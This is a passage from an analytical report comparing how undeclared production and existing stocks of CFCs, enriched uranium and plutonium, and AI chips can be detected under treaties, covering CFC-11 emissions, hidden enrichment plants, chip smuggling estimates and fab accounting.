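*30 × √8,000 ≈ 2,680 person-days a year*

That is enough for seven inspectors every day of the year. If ten smaller plants shared the same 8,000 kg, each would have a maximum of about 850 person-days, enough for more than two inspectors every day, and the combined maximum would be about 8,500 person-days. Each smaller plant would also have a yearly error of 8 kg instead of 80 kg.

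Concentrating the work in one plant therefore saves the agency nearly 6,000 inspection days a year at these limits and makes it feasible to keep inspectors there constantly. But with such high throughput, a 1 per cent measurement error amounts to ten significant quantities at a single site. More inspectors cannot remove that error without better instruments. For CFCs, governments could accept much weaker checks and still get most of the benefit of having few producers.

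## Production at undeclared plants

Inspectors can draw up a material balance only for a plant they know about. The argument's fourth premise is that somebody would notice production anywhere else, but the number of known producers is weak evidence for that. A treaty benefits when few parties could make the product undetected. That group can be large even when few plants are declared, and it can grow without any change in the declared plants.

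How much a hidden plant matters depends partly on how long it runs:

*undeclared output = output per year × years before discovery*

Finding a hidden CFC plant after five years may be soon enough, because the damage builds up slowly. But a hidden enrichment plant that makes one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium a year has made enough for a weapon by the end of its first year.

### CFC-11 after 2012

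Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, and the Montreal Protocol banned nearly all of it from 2010. Old insulating foam still held about 1.4 million tonnes, which was slowly leaking out. As that stock shrank, the amount in the air should have fallen faster each year.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions rose after 2012. The concentration of CFC-11 at remote stations fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from 2015 to 2017. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, they estimated that emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year before 2012 to 67,000 in 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in air circulation could account for up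 to half of this increase.

The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had widened by half, and no simulation with constant emissions reproduced that. Measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii suggested that the extra gas came from eastern Asia. The observatory receives polluted air from that region in autumn. Two other industrial chemicals had risen and fallen together in that air every year since 2009, but CFC-11 began to follow the same pattern only after 2012.

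The team also considered whether old foam could be the source. That would have required the share of the stock escaping each year to double within 15 years, but emissions in the United States, which had a lot of old foam, had fallen between 2008 and 2014. Nobody had yet seen a plant, but Montzka and colleagues concluded by elimination that someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had told its investigators they used CFC-11 to make foam. The agency's *Chemical Nightmare* (2022) describes illegal production and use in China's foam industry, which the Protocol's compliance system had missed for years. Unlike air samples, such interviews can identify companies, but they are weak evidence of quantity.

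*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) then narrowed down the location. The study used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and traced the polluted air back with wind models. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. Most of this increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The whole increase from eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

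The source of the rest is unknown. Only a few regions, mainly in eastern Asia, Europe, North America and Australia, had stations close enough to trace emissions to a country. Emissions from producers in most of Africa, South America or southern Asia would have added to the global total, but nobody could have located them. If the plants had been in one of those regions, the investigation might have ended with the 2018 paper.

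China's environment ministry responded with nationwide inspections. It reported finding only a few illegal producers, with far too little CFC-11 to explain emissions of thousands of tonnes a year. Even so, global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008 to 2012 level. Emissions from eastern China fell at the same time. Regional emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, had started falling slightly earlier, which suggests that plants in the region were making CFC-11 and not just using up old stock.

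About five years passed between the first rise in emissions and publication of the finding. At 13,000 tonnes a year, the extra emissions over that time come to about 65,000 tonnes, or 8 per cent of what the industry survey recorded for CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1987. Production was probably much higher, because foam traps most of the gas for decades. A 2021 estimate puts the addition to the world's stock at between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes. The emissions figure is also disputed. The Environmental Investigation Agency cites a reanalysis that puts unexpected emissions at 23,200 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, nearly twice the original estimate.

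It is also unclear what kind of plant was responsible. The Protocol's technical panel considered both very small workshops and large existing chemical plants plausible. If workshops were responsible, checking the short list of CFC manufacturers would not have found them. Inspectors might have caught a large plant that made other chemicals legally, but the Protocol had no inspectors to send.

### What the treaty's members have changed

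In 2019 the Protocol's secretariat listed weaknesses in how the treaty deals with illegal production and trade. Members have discussed the list since 2020, and in 2021 they asked for options to fill the gaps in atmospheric monitoring. By October 2025 their decisions had mostly concerned this monitoring and the exchange of information about illegal trade, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025). More monitoring stations would help find the next hidden source sooner, but would not give anyone the right to enter a suspected plant.

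The treaty requires a licence for every import and export of the controlled chemicals, but national licensing has stayed uneven. The secretariat reviewed 100 licensing systems and found that only 70 explicitly mentioned exports, and only 25 were fully electronic and linked to customs clearance. The Environmental Investigation Agency points out that governments only have to report that they have a system, and that no outside body checks whether it works.

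Other gases have raised the same suspicion. Government reports implied that about 2,200 tonnes of HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, escaped in 2019, but air measurements put the figure at 17,200 tonnes. Known plants may be venting gas they had promised to destroy, or some HCFC-22 production may be undeclared. Air samples alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

CFC-11 is still close to the best case for detecting hidden production. Unlike enriched uranium, it escapes into the air, lasts there for decades and has almost no natural source, so a few remote stations can monitor emissions worldwide.

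### From diffusion plants to centrifuges

The first large enrichment plants were hard to overlook. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers, and molecules containing uranium-235 pass through slightly more often because they are lighter. The two kinds of molecule have masses of 349 and 352, so even a perfect stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of only:

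*√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043*

Enriching natural uranium to reactor fuel with 4 per cent uranium-235 means raising the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about 5.8 times. Each gaseous diffusion stage can multiply that ratio by at most 1.0043, so the smallest possible number of stages is ln 5.8 ÷ ln 1.0043, or a little over 400. Real plants needed more than a thousand. Every stage had to compress the gas again, which took enormous amounts of electricity. The diffusion building that the United States put up at Oak Ridge during the Second World War had two wings, each about half a mile long.

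A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules gather near the wall. One machine separates the gas far more than a diffusion stage does. If each stage raises the ratio by a factor of 1.3, the same calculation gives a minimum of seven stages. The gas also needs much less pumping. Diffusion used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, while modern centrifuges use around 50. A plant with a capacity of a million units a year would therefore need about 270 megawatts with diffusion and less than 6 with centrifuges.

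Size and power use therefore stopped being reliable signs of an enrichment plant. The owner of a centrifuge plant can also start with a short cascade, which works as soon as it is connected, and add more later.

All five recognised nuclear-weapon states built diffusion plants, but few other countries did. Pakistan, India, Brazil, Iran and North Korea have since built centrifuge plants. A network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, saving them years of development. R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) argues that many countries, including developing ones, could now build basic centrifuges with little or no foreign help. If so, export controls can delay a centrifuge programme but may not prevent it.

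The group of possible producers is still limited, because centrifuges need strong materials and precise machining. Iraq and Libya both worked on them without ever getting a production plant running. But the group is larger than the 11 countries on the fissile materials panel's list, and counting current plant owners doesn't show how large it is.

### How outsiders found the hidden enrichment plants

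**Iraq.** Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Elsewhere, Iraq was building plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat to separate uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had given up decades earlier. The plants were large and used a lot of power, which should have exposed them, but foreign analysts were not looking for that method. After the war, an Iraqi defector described the programme. Inspectors with new powers from the UN Security Council then photographed lorries carrying the magnets away, and in July 1991 Iraq admitted the programme, which had been running for most of a decade.

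An exiled Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. Analysts then identified it in commercial satellite images, and the IAEA visited in February 2003. A foreign intelligence service may have given the group its information, but the source is disputed. The rule then in force required a country to give the IAEA a plant's design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so Iran could build most of Natanz without telling the IAEA.

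The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the Fordow plant, inside a mountain near Qom, in September 2009. Their intelligence services had followed its construction for several years. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant a few days before the announcement, apparently because it knew the plant was about to be revealed.

**North Korea.** In November 2010 North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. Foreign satellites had photographed Yongbyon for years, but the images did not show what was inside the buildings. In 2018 researchers outside government publicly identified a suspected second plant, at Kangson near Pyongyang, which American intelligence had reportedly known about for much longer. The fissile materials panel lists only Yongbyon. Doubt about other plants is one reason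 estimates of the country's highly enriched uranium vary so widely.

Routine inspection of declared plants did not lead to the hidden plant in any of these cases. Insiders or foreign intelligence services found most of them, with satellite images as confirmation, and North Korea chose to show its plant. The delays ranged from about two years to nearly a decade. Their average is likely to be too low because it leaves out any plants still hidden.

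Governments gave inspectors wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear program. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the agency access to more sites and information. Inspectors also take swipe samples, which in 2003 revealed particles of highly enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop even though Iran had renovated it before allowing sampling.

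Still, discovery can depend more on politics than on any technique. Several tonnes of nuclear material that Syria's previous government had never declared became known because the government changed, and the new one showed the material to the IAEA in August 2026 (Davenport 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*).

### Iran since June 2025

Iran had a history of undeclared activity before the recent attacks. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) reports that the IAEA investigated Iran from 2002 to 2015 and opened another major investigation in 2019. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, returned to the older rule on design information and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. The agency could still check the declared plants, but it no longer knew how many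 centrifuges Iran was making.

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about its fourth enrichment plant, a new one at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but cancelled when Israel began its attacks that morning, and they have never been inside. In a February 2026 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA acknowledged that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, although inspectors normally know where a declared plant is.

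By late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors back into every undamaged facility that held nuclear material, but into none of the damaged ones. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Between then and early June, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran then allowed no visits during the period covered by the agency's next report, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Inspectors returned in September, but only to Bushehr, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

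That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, according to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. China and Russia voted against the referral, and both can veto action by the Council.

The agency's report of 13 November 2026 changes little. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors can no longer verify 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent and 8,599.6 kg at lower levels. At 60 per cent, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon is already done, so a hidden plant using this material could be much smaller than one starting from natural uranium.

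Without access, the search is back to the kinds of evidence that exposed Natanz and Fordow:

- **Satellite images.** In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. It could not tell what the vehicles were doing.
- **Expert judgement.** The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* concludes that the new plant was meant to go inside those tunnels. Diplomats have told Reuters the same, though a senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026).
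- **Construction work.** Building has surged at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried complex near Natanz, but the site may not yet be able to enrich uranium. This comes from an analysis by a Washington research centre that Iran International's *Construction surges at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) summarises.
- **Informants.** The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, The Business Times reports. Iran replied that the reward could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy, which is a further reason for it to keep them out.

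Before the attacks inspectors knew Iran's few enrichment plants well, but that does not tell them where the uranium is now.

### Whether a hidden fab would show

No treaty limits AI chips, so there has never been an illegal fab to look for. The evidence comes from legal fabs and supports some common claims better than others.

| Sign | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Size | TSMC planned more than 160,000 square metres of cleanroom for the first three phases of one Tainan fab | A hidden fab would have to be anywhere near that large |
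| Power | One EUV machine draws about a megawatt | The whole fab would stand out from other industry |
| Imported machines | Only ASML sells EUV machines, and each one travels in about 40 freight containers | Someone would notice a single machine going astray |
| Supplier visits | ASML's engineers install and maintain the machines | A fab could not keep running for long without them |
| Skilled staff | TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab to 2025, citing a shortage of experienced workers | Outsiders would notice the recruitment, or staff would talk |

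A hidden fab need not be as large as TSMC's, so size is a less reliable sign of one than it may seem. If each wafer yields 30 working processors of about 800 square millimetres, a fab that finished only 1,000 wafers a month would make 360,000 processors a year, or about a million if it went unnoticed for three years. TSMC's largest fabs handle more than 100 times as many wafers. The Belgian research institute imec does advanced chip research with EUV equipment in about 12,000 square metres of cleanroom, which would fit inside an ordinary warehouse, although a research line would struggle to keep up steady output.

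A small fab would also be hard to identify by its power use, because it might draw tens of megawatts, as many other factories do. Its chips would be easier to detect once they were running. If each one used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a year's output would need 540 megawatts.

The machines are much stronger evidence, because even a fab that makes few wafers needs at least one EUV machine. But one would be enough for the fab in this example. If each wafer needs 15 EUV exposures and the machine handles 150 wafers an hour, the month's work takes about 100 hours. A register of EUV machines would therefore have to account for every one, including those that chipmakers resell or retire.

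That register would miss fabs like SMIC's that use older lithography machines, and any EUV machine that ASML had not built. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret Chinese project that employed former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The news came from people who knew about the project, much as it had in Iraq. Skilled staff can therefore expose a secret project, but not necessarily quickly, since the prototype was finished months before the report appeared.

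Outsiders have also learned about production from the chips themselves. In 2022 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a cryptocurrency-mining processor that had been on sale for about a year and found that SMIC had made it with a more advanced process than the company had announced. Taking chips apart is the closest thing the chip industry has to a swipe sample, but it depends on someone selling the product, so analysts would have nothing to examine if a government used all its illegal chips in its own data centres.

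Air samples taken from a distance would not help much either. Fabs and display-screen factories both release fluorinated gases such as nitrogen trifluoride, so a rise in these gases would not show that anyone was making AI chips.

Building an advanced fab in secret is probably harder today than building a centrifuge plant, because a fab needs hundreds of specialised machines from a small group of suppliers who know their customers. Centrifuges once depended on a few suppliers as well, but the number of possible producers grew when the Khan network sold the designs and more countries learned to make the parts themselves.

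## Goods already made: stocks, resale and smuggling

The argument's fifth premise is that inspectors can either track the goods that already exist or safely ignore them. Checks on producers cover only the flow, which is what plants make each year. The stock sits with the owners, who may far outnumber the producers and may live in countries that make none of the good. A simple sum links the two:

*stock next year = stock this year + production − retirement*

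Retirement means anything that leaves the stock, such as gas that leaks, uranium that someone dilutes into reactor fuel, or a chip that fails.

### Growth and a production halt

AI chips are the clearest example of how growth shrinks an old stock's share of the total. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, measures the stock in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100 chip. Its article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. According to Epoch AI, the stock had tripled during that year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were less than a year old. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

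The table assumes that this growth continues and that no chips are taken out of use. The last column shows what happens if production stops at the end of 2026.

| End of year | Stock if production keeps growing (million H100-equivalents) | Share made by the end of 2025 | Stock if production stops after 2026 (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 2026 | 53 | 38% | 53 |
| 2027 | 137 | 15% | 53 |
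| 2028 | 345 | 6% | 53 |

If production keeps growing, a treaty that tracked only new chips would soon cover most of the total stock. The share covered depends on the growth rate. If yearly additions grew by only 50 per cent a year, chips made by the end of 2025 would still be about 17 per cent of the stock at the end of 2028.

The treaty depends more on finding existing chips when its limit on production is stricter. If production halts completely, the existing stock no longer shrinks as a share of all chips, and every chip left to check is already with its owner. Inspectors at the fabs could confirm that production had stopped, but they would learn nothing about the 53 million H100-equivalents already sold.

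Chips already sold can be a large amount of computing power even when they are a small share of the total. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 20 million sold by then could equip eleven developers of that size, even after they had become 6 per cent of the total. Ignoring these chips is reasonable if the danger comes from having more computing power than anyone else, but not if it comes from passing some fixed amount.

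### CFCs in foam and refrigerators

When rich countries stopped making CFCs in 1996, millions of refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam panels still contained them. If old foam accounted for nearly all of the 54,000 tonnes of CFC-11 emitted each year before 2012, it was losing slightly less than 4 per cent of its 1.4 million tonnes a year. At that rate, half would be gone in about 18 years. The Montreal Protocol does not require governments to recover the gas before it leaks. Unless someone collects and destroys it, the stock shrinks by escaping into the air and damaging the ozone layer, which the treaty is meant to protect.

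The old equipment also created a market for CFCs, because its owners needed refills. Developing countries could legally make and use CFCs until 2010, 14 years after the gas was almost entirely banned elsewhere. DeSombre traces the black market partly to measures that governments took outside the treaty. The United States, for example, taxed CFCs from 1990, and by 1995 the tax had reached $5.35 a pound, so selling untaxed gas was profitable even before the ban.

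Officials, industry and campaigners estimated the illegal trade in CFCs in the 1990s at about 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year worldwide. Roughly 10,000 tonnes a year or more may have entered the United States around the middle of the decade. Nobody measured the trade directly. Even the lowest world figure exceeds the 13,000 tonnes a year of unexplained CFC-11 emissions that Montzka and colleagues later found, though much of the smuggled gas would have gone into equipment before it escaped.

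American customs, tax and environmental agencies ran a joint campaign against CFC smuggling from the mid-1990s. By the end of the decade they had seized around 1,000 tonnes, and prosecutors had won dozens of convictions. Smuggling had run at 10,000 tonnes a year for several years, so the seizures were a few per cent of the total. Smuggling into the United States declined in the late 1990s, but it is hard to credit enforcement alone, because the cars that needed CFCs were also being scrapped.

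In 1997, more than a year after the rich countries' phase-out, the Protocol's members agreed to an amendment creating a licensing system for trade. The amendment bound only the countries that ratified it, and by September 1999, 24 of the 170 members had done so, according to DeSombre.

Having few producers did little to prevent CFC smuggling. Much of the smuggled gas came from factories that governments knew about and that were allowed to make it, and the offence took place after the factories had sold it.

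### Uranium and plutonium from the Cold War

Friess and colleagues estimate how much highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium existed at the start of 2024. Their totals are rounded.

| Status | Highly enriched uranium (tonnes) | Separated plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
| Set aside from weapons, but without outside checks | 130 | 265 |
| Under safeguards or other monitoring | 10 | 160 |
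| Total | 1,240 | 565 |

Less than 1 per cent of the world's highly enriched uranium is under outside checks, compared with about 28 per cent of the plutonium. Russia and the United States hold about 94 per cent of this uranium. Most of it is decades old, since the United States stopped producing it in 1992 and the Soviet Union stopped producing it for weapons in 1988.

The list of operating reprocessing plants is a poor guide to who has plutonium. Britain no longer runs a large reprocessing plant but owns about 120 tonnes, more than any country except Russia. Japan's Rokkasho plant has not yet opened, but Japan owns 44.5 tonnes, or more than 5,500 significant quantities. About four-fifths of Japan's plutonium is in Britain and France. Rokkasho would produce 8 tonnes in a year at full capacity, which would add only 1.4 per cent to the world's stock.

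Inspecting current plants also cannot resolve uncertainty about how much was produced in the past. Friess and colleagues estimate Russia's highly enriched uranium for weapons at 672 tonnes, plus or minus 120. At 90 per cent enrichment, those 120 tonnes would contain about 108 tonnes of uranium-235, more than 4,000 significant quantities. The same researchers give 25 tonnes for France but cite a 2014 analysis suggesting 6 to 10, because the French enrichment plant may have been smaller and run for less time than outsiders had assumed. China has not declared its civilian plutonium stocks since reporting those for the end of 2016.

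Owners have trouble with their own records too. The US government's account of the plutonium it made or acquired between 1944 and 2009 showed a gap of 2.4 tonnes, or 300 significant quantities, between the books and the measured stock. Poor measurements in the early decades are the most likely explanation, but a foreign inspector who found such a gap could not rule out a hidden reserve.

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so waiting does little to reduce the stock. It shrinks only when an owner uses it up or dilutes it. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. That amount equals 40 per cent of the world's remaining highly enriched uranium, and is a far larger reduction than any search for undeclared material has achieved.

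Disagreement over existing stocks has also held up a treaty on new production. Governments have discussed a ban on making fissile material for weapons since the 1990s, but Pakistan has blocked formal negotiations for most of the period since 2009. It objects that a ban on production alone would leave it permanently with a smaller stock than India's.

### Who holds the installed AI chips

The stock of AI chips is much less scattered than the stock of CFCs was. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that customs records suggest 72 per cent of the computing power sold in that period went to the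 United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself.

A census of chips could therefore start with five American companies. Counting only their chips would still miss 29 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, or nearly 6 million, which is more than three times what OpenAI was using.

The owner and the user of a chip are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts those chips under the cloud company's name. It also does not record where a company's chips are. To learn what a chip was doing, inspectors would need the owner's records of who rented it, as well as proof that it existed.

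These figures come from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, since nobody has counted the chips on site. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). The error was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

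Chips last several years, though people in the industry disagree about the exact number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still working and newer sales far exceed the number retired.

Shortages are keeping old chips in use. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years before. It also reports that Meta planned to run some older data centres for longer because it could not buy enough new servers. A treaty that limited production would make chips scarcer still, so owners would have more reason to keep old ones running.

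### Estimates of chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling is the best available test of whether anyone can track these chips after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

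Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. The first adds up public allegations of chips that left legitimate supply chains, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The model then lowers this total to account for false claims and chips that never reached China, and raises the result to account for undiscovered cases. Its middle assumption is that about a quarter of the smuggling has been discovered, but it allows for anything from 10 per cent to well over half. That assumption is based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is not a measurement of chip smuggling.

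The second method estimates sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal, by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, the model uses 38 to 150 vendors and a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips for a typical vendor. It then adds an allowance for buyers who avoid the open market.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
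| CNAS, from the Chinese market | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, extending the CNAS figure | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diverted chips | to end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from the Chinese market | to end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

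The agreement between these figures is weaker support than it seems because they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took its sales per vendor from the same source. CNAS (2025) found 132 online listings in China that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Trade figures provide a more independent check. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although the figures do not show what was in the servers.

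Documents that name individual chips show far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, along with 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes had bought. The group says these figures almost certainly understate the true volume. Public records can prove that smuggling happens, but estimates of its size depend on assumptions about what the records miss.

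One case resembles a nuclear material balance. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove that anyone sent chips to China, and the allegations against Megaspeed remain unproven. The comparison was possible only because a single seller knew what it had supplied and could inspect the buyer's sites.

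### Prosecutions

The largest American case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others over servers worth $2.5 billion. FDD (2026) notes that the indictment does not name the company itself. It is less clear how much reached China. According to Epoch AI's reading of the indictment, $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, and $510 million of them were shipped to China in April and May 2025. FDD puts shipments in those two months at $150 million. A second case the same month concerned $170 million, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

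Cases that ended in a conviction have been smaller. The American firm Hao Global pleaded guilty in 2025, and its plea deal covers 1,776 H100s. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for most of the chips in Epoch AI's table of allegations, and no court has ruled on either case.

Prosecutions still help to measure the stock. Once investigators catch a repeat smuggler, they can find years of earlier sales in the records. This is why Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for smuggled chips than for drugs, where the police mainly count what they intercept. But finding records of the chips does not recover them, so a country could still have more chips than a treaty allows.

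### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would let someone track a chip after it is sold. One method sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the sender, if the reply really comes from that chip. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks of this kind on exported chips. The bill would accept timed signals, inspections or statements by the companies. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do the checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia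 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm what Foster said.

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put the act in the final text. The act was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, something it has done every year for half a century.

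The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would give the government up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this version allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the hexapartite countries reached the same conclusion about centrifuge halls when they agreed on unannounced visits in the 1980s.

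The act would also cover only part of the stock of chips. The committee's wording applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It does not seem to cover a chip that was already abroad when the rule began and never changes hands. It also does not cover chips in the United States, which has most of the computing power. That makes sense for an export control, but a treaty limiting every country's chips would have to cover American ones too.

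### How fast the three stocks shrink

| | CFCs | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main holders | Millions of equipment owners | A few governments | Five companies, with 71% |
| How the stock shrinks | The gas leaks out | Owners dilute it or use it up | Chips fail or owners scrap them |
| Time for half to disappear | About 18 years for CFC-11 in foam | 24,000 years for plutonium-239 | Probably several years, but disputed |

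After a production halt, a stock of CFCs that inspectors miss does limited harm before it runs out, while a missed stock of plutonium stays dangerous for longer than any treaty could last. Chips fall in between. A halt would make it hard for smugglers and secret owners to replace chips that failed, which would help inspectors.

But a halt would also stop chips from becoming outdated. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a hidden cluster now falls behind quickly. Without new chips, it would fall behind only as its chips wore out, and better software could make it more capable. Suppose that each year a tenth of the remaining chips fail and developers halve the computation needed for a given result. After three years, 73 per cent of the chips would be left, and they could do almost six times as much as the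 full cluster could at the start.

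## Checking the output of chip factories

No treaty provides for counting the chips a factory makes. Most proposals for doing so come from researchers who want governments to limit frontier AI. Chipmakers already keep records for their own use, and an American export rule requires fabs to ask about their customers. The proposals rely on the fact that chips, unlike CFCs or uranium, are separate items, so an inspector can count them, number each one and look for the same number later.

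### Seven places to count

An AI chip starts as one of several dozen identical rectangles, called dies, on a silicon wafer. The wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, where machines print its layers through masks, which are patterned plates each made for one chip design. Test equipment then checks every die, and the dies that pass go on to packaging, final testing and shipment.

| Stage | What companies already record | What an inspector could compare it with |
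|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | Each wafer's number, batch and intended product | Purchases of blank wafers, and use of the masks for that design |
| Finished wafers | Wafers completed, and wafers scrapped at each step | Wafers started about three months earlier |
| Tested dies | A map of passes and failures on each wafer | The number of dies printed on the wafer, and a retest of some failures |
| Memory delivery | Memory stacks ordered and received | The memory makers' own sales records |
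| Packaging | Dies and stacks used, and packages completed or rejected | Good dies and memory received |
| Final test | The result and serial number of each chip | Packages completed |
| Shipment | Customer, invoice and any export licence | Serial numbers at the server maker or data centre |

Companies already keep these records because they need them to control quality and bill customers, so a treaty would not require new ones. But almost all of the records are private. TSMC publishes its total wafer shipments, roughly 13 million in 2024, but not how many of those wafers carried AI chips.

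A fab could falsify any one of these figures, but it would have more trouble making the false figure agree with another company's books. This makes memory a useful check. Each H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia, the chip's designer, buys from the memory makers. Anyone who hid 10,000 H100s would also have to explain where 50,000 stacks had gone.

### 30,000 unexplained chips

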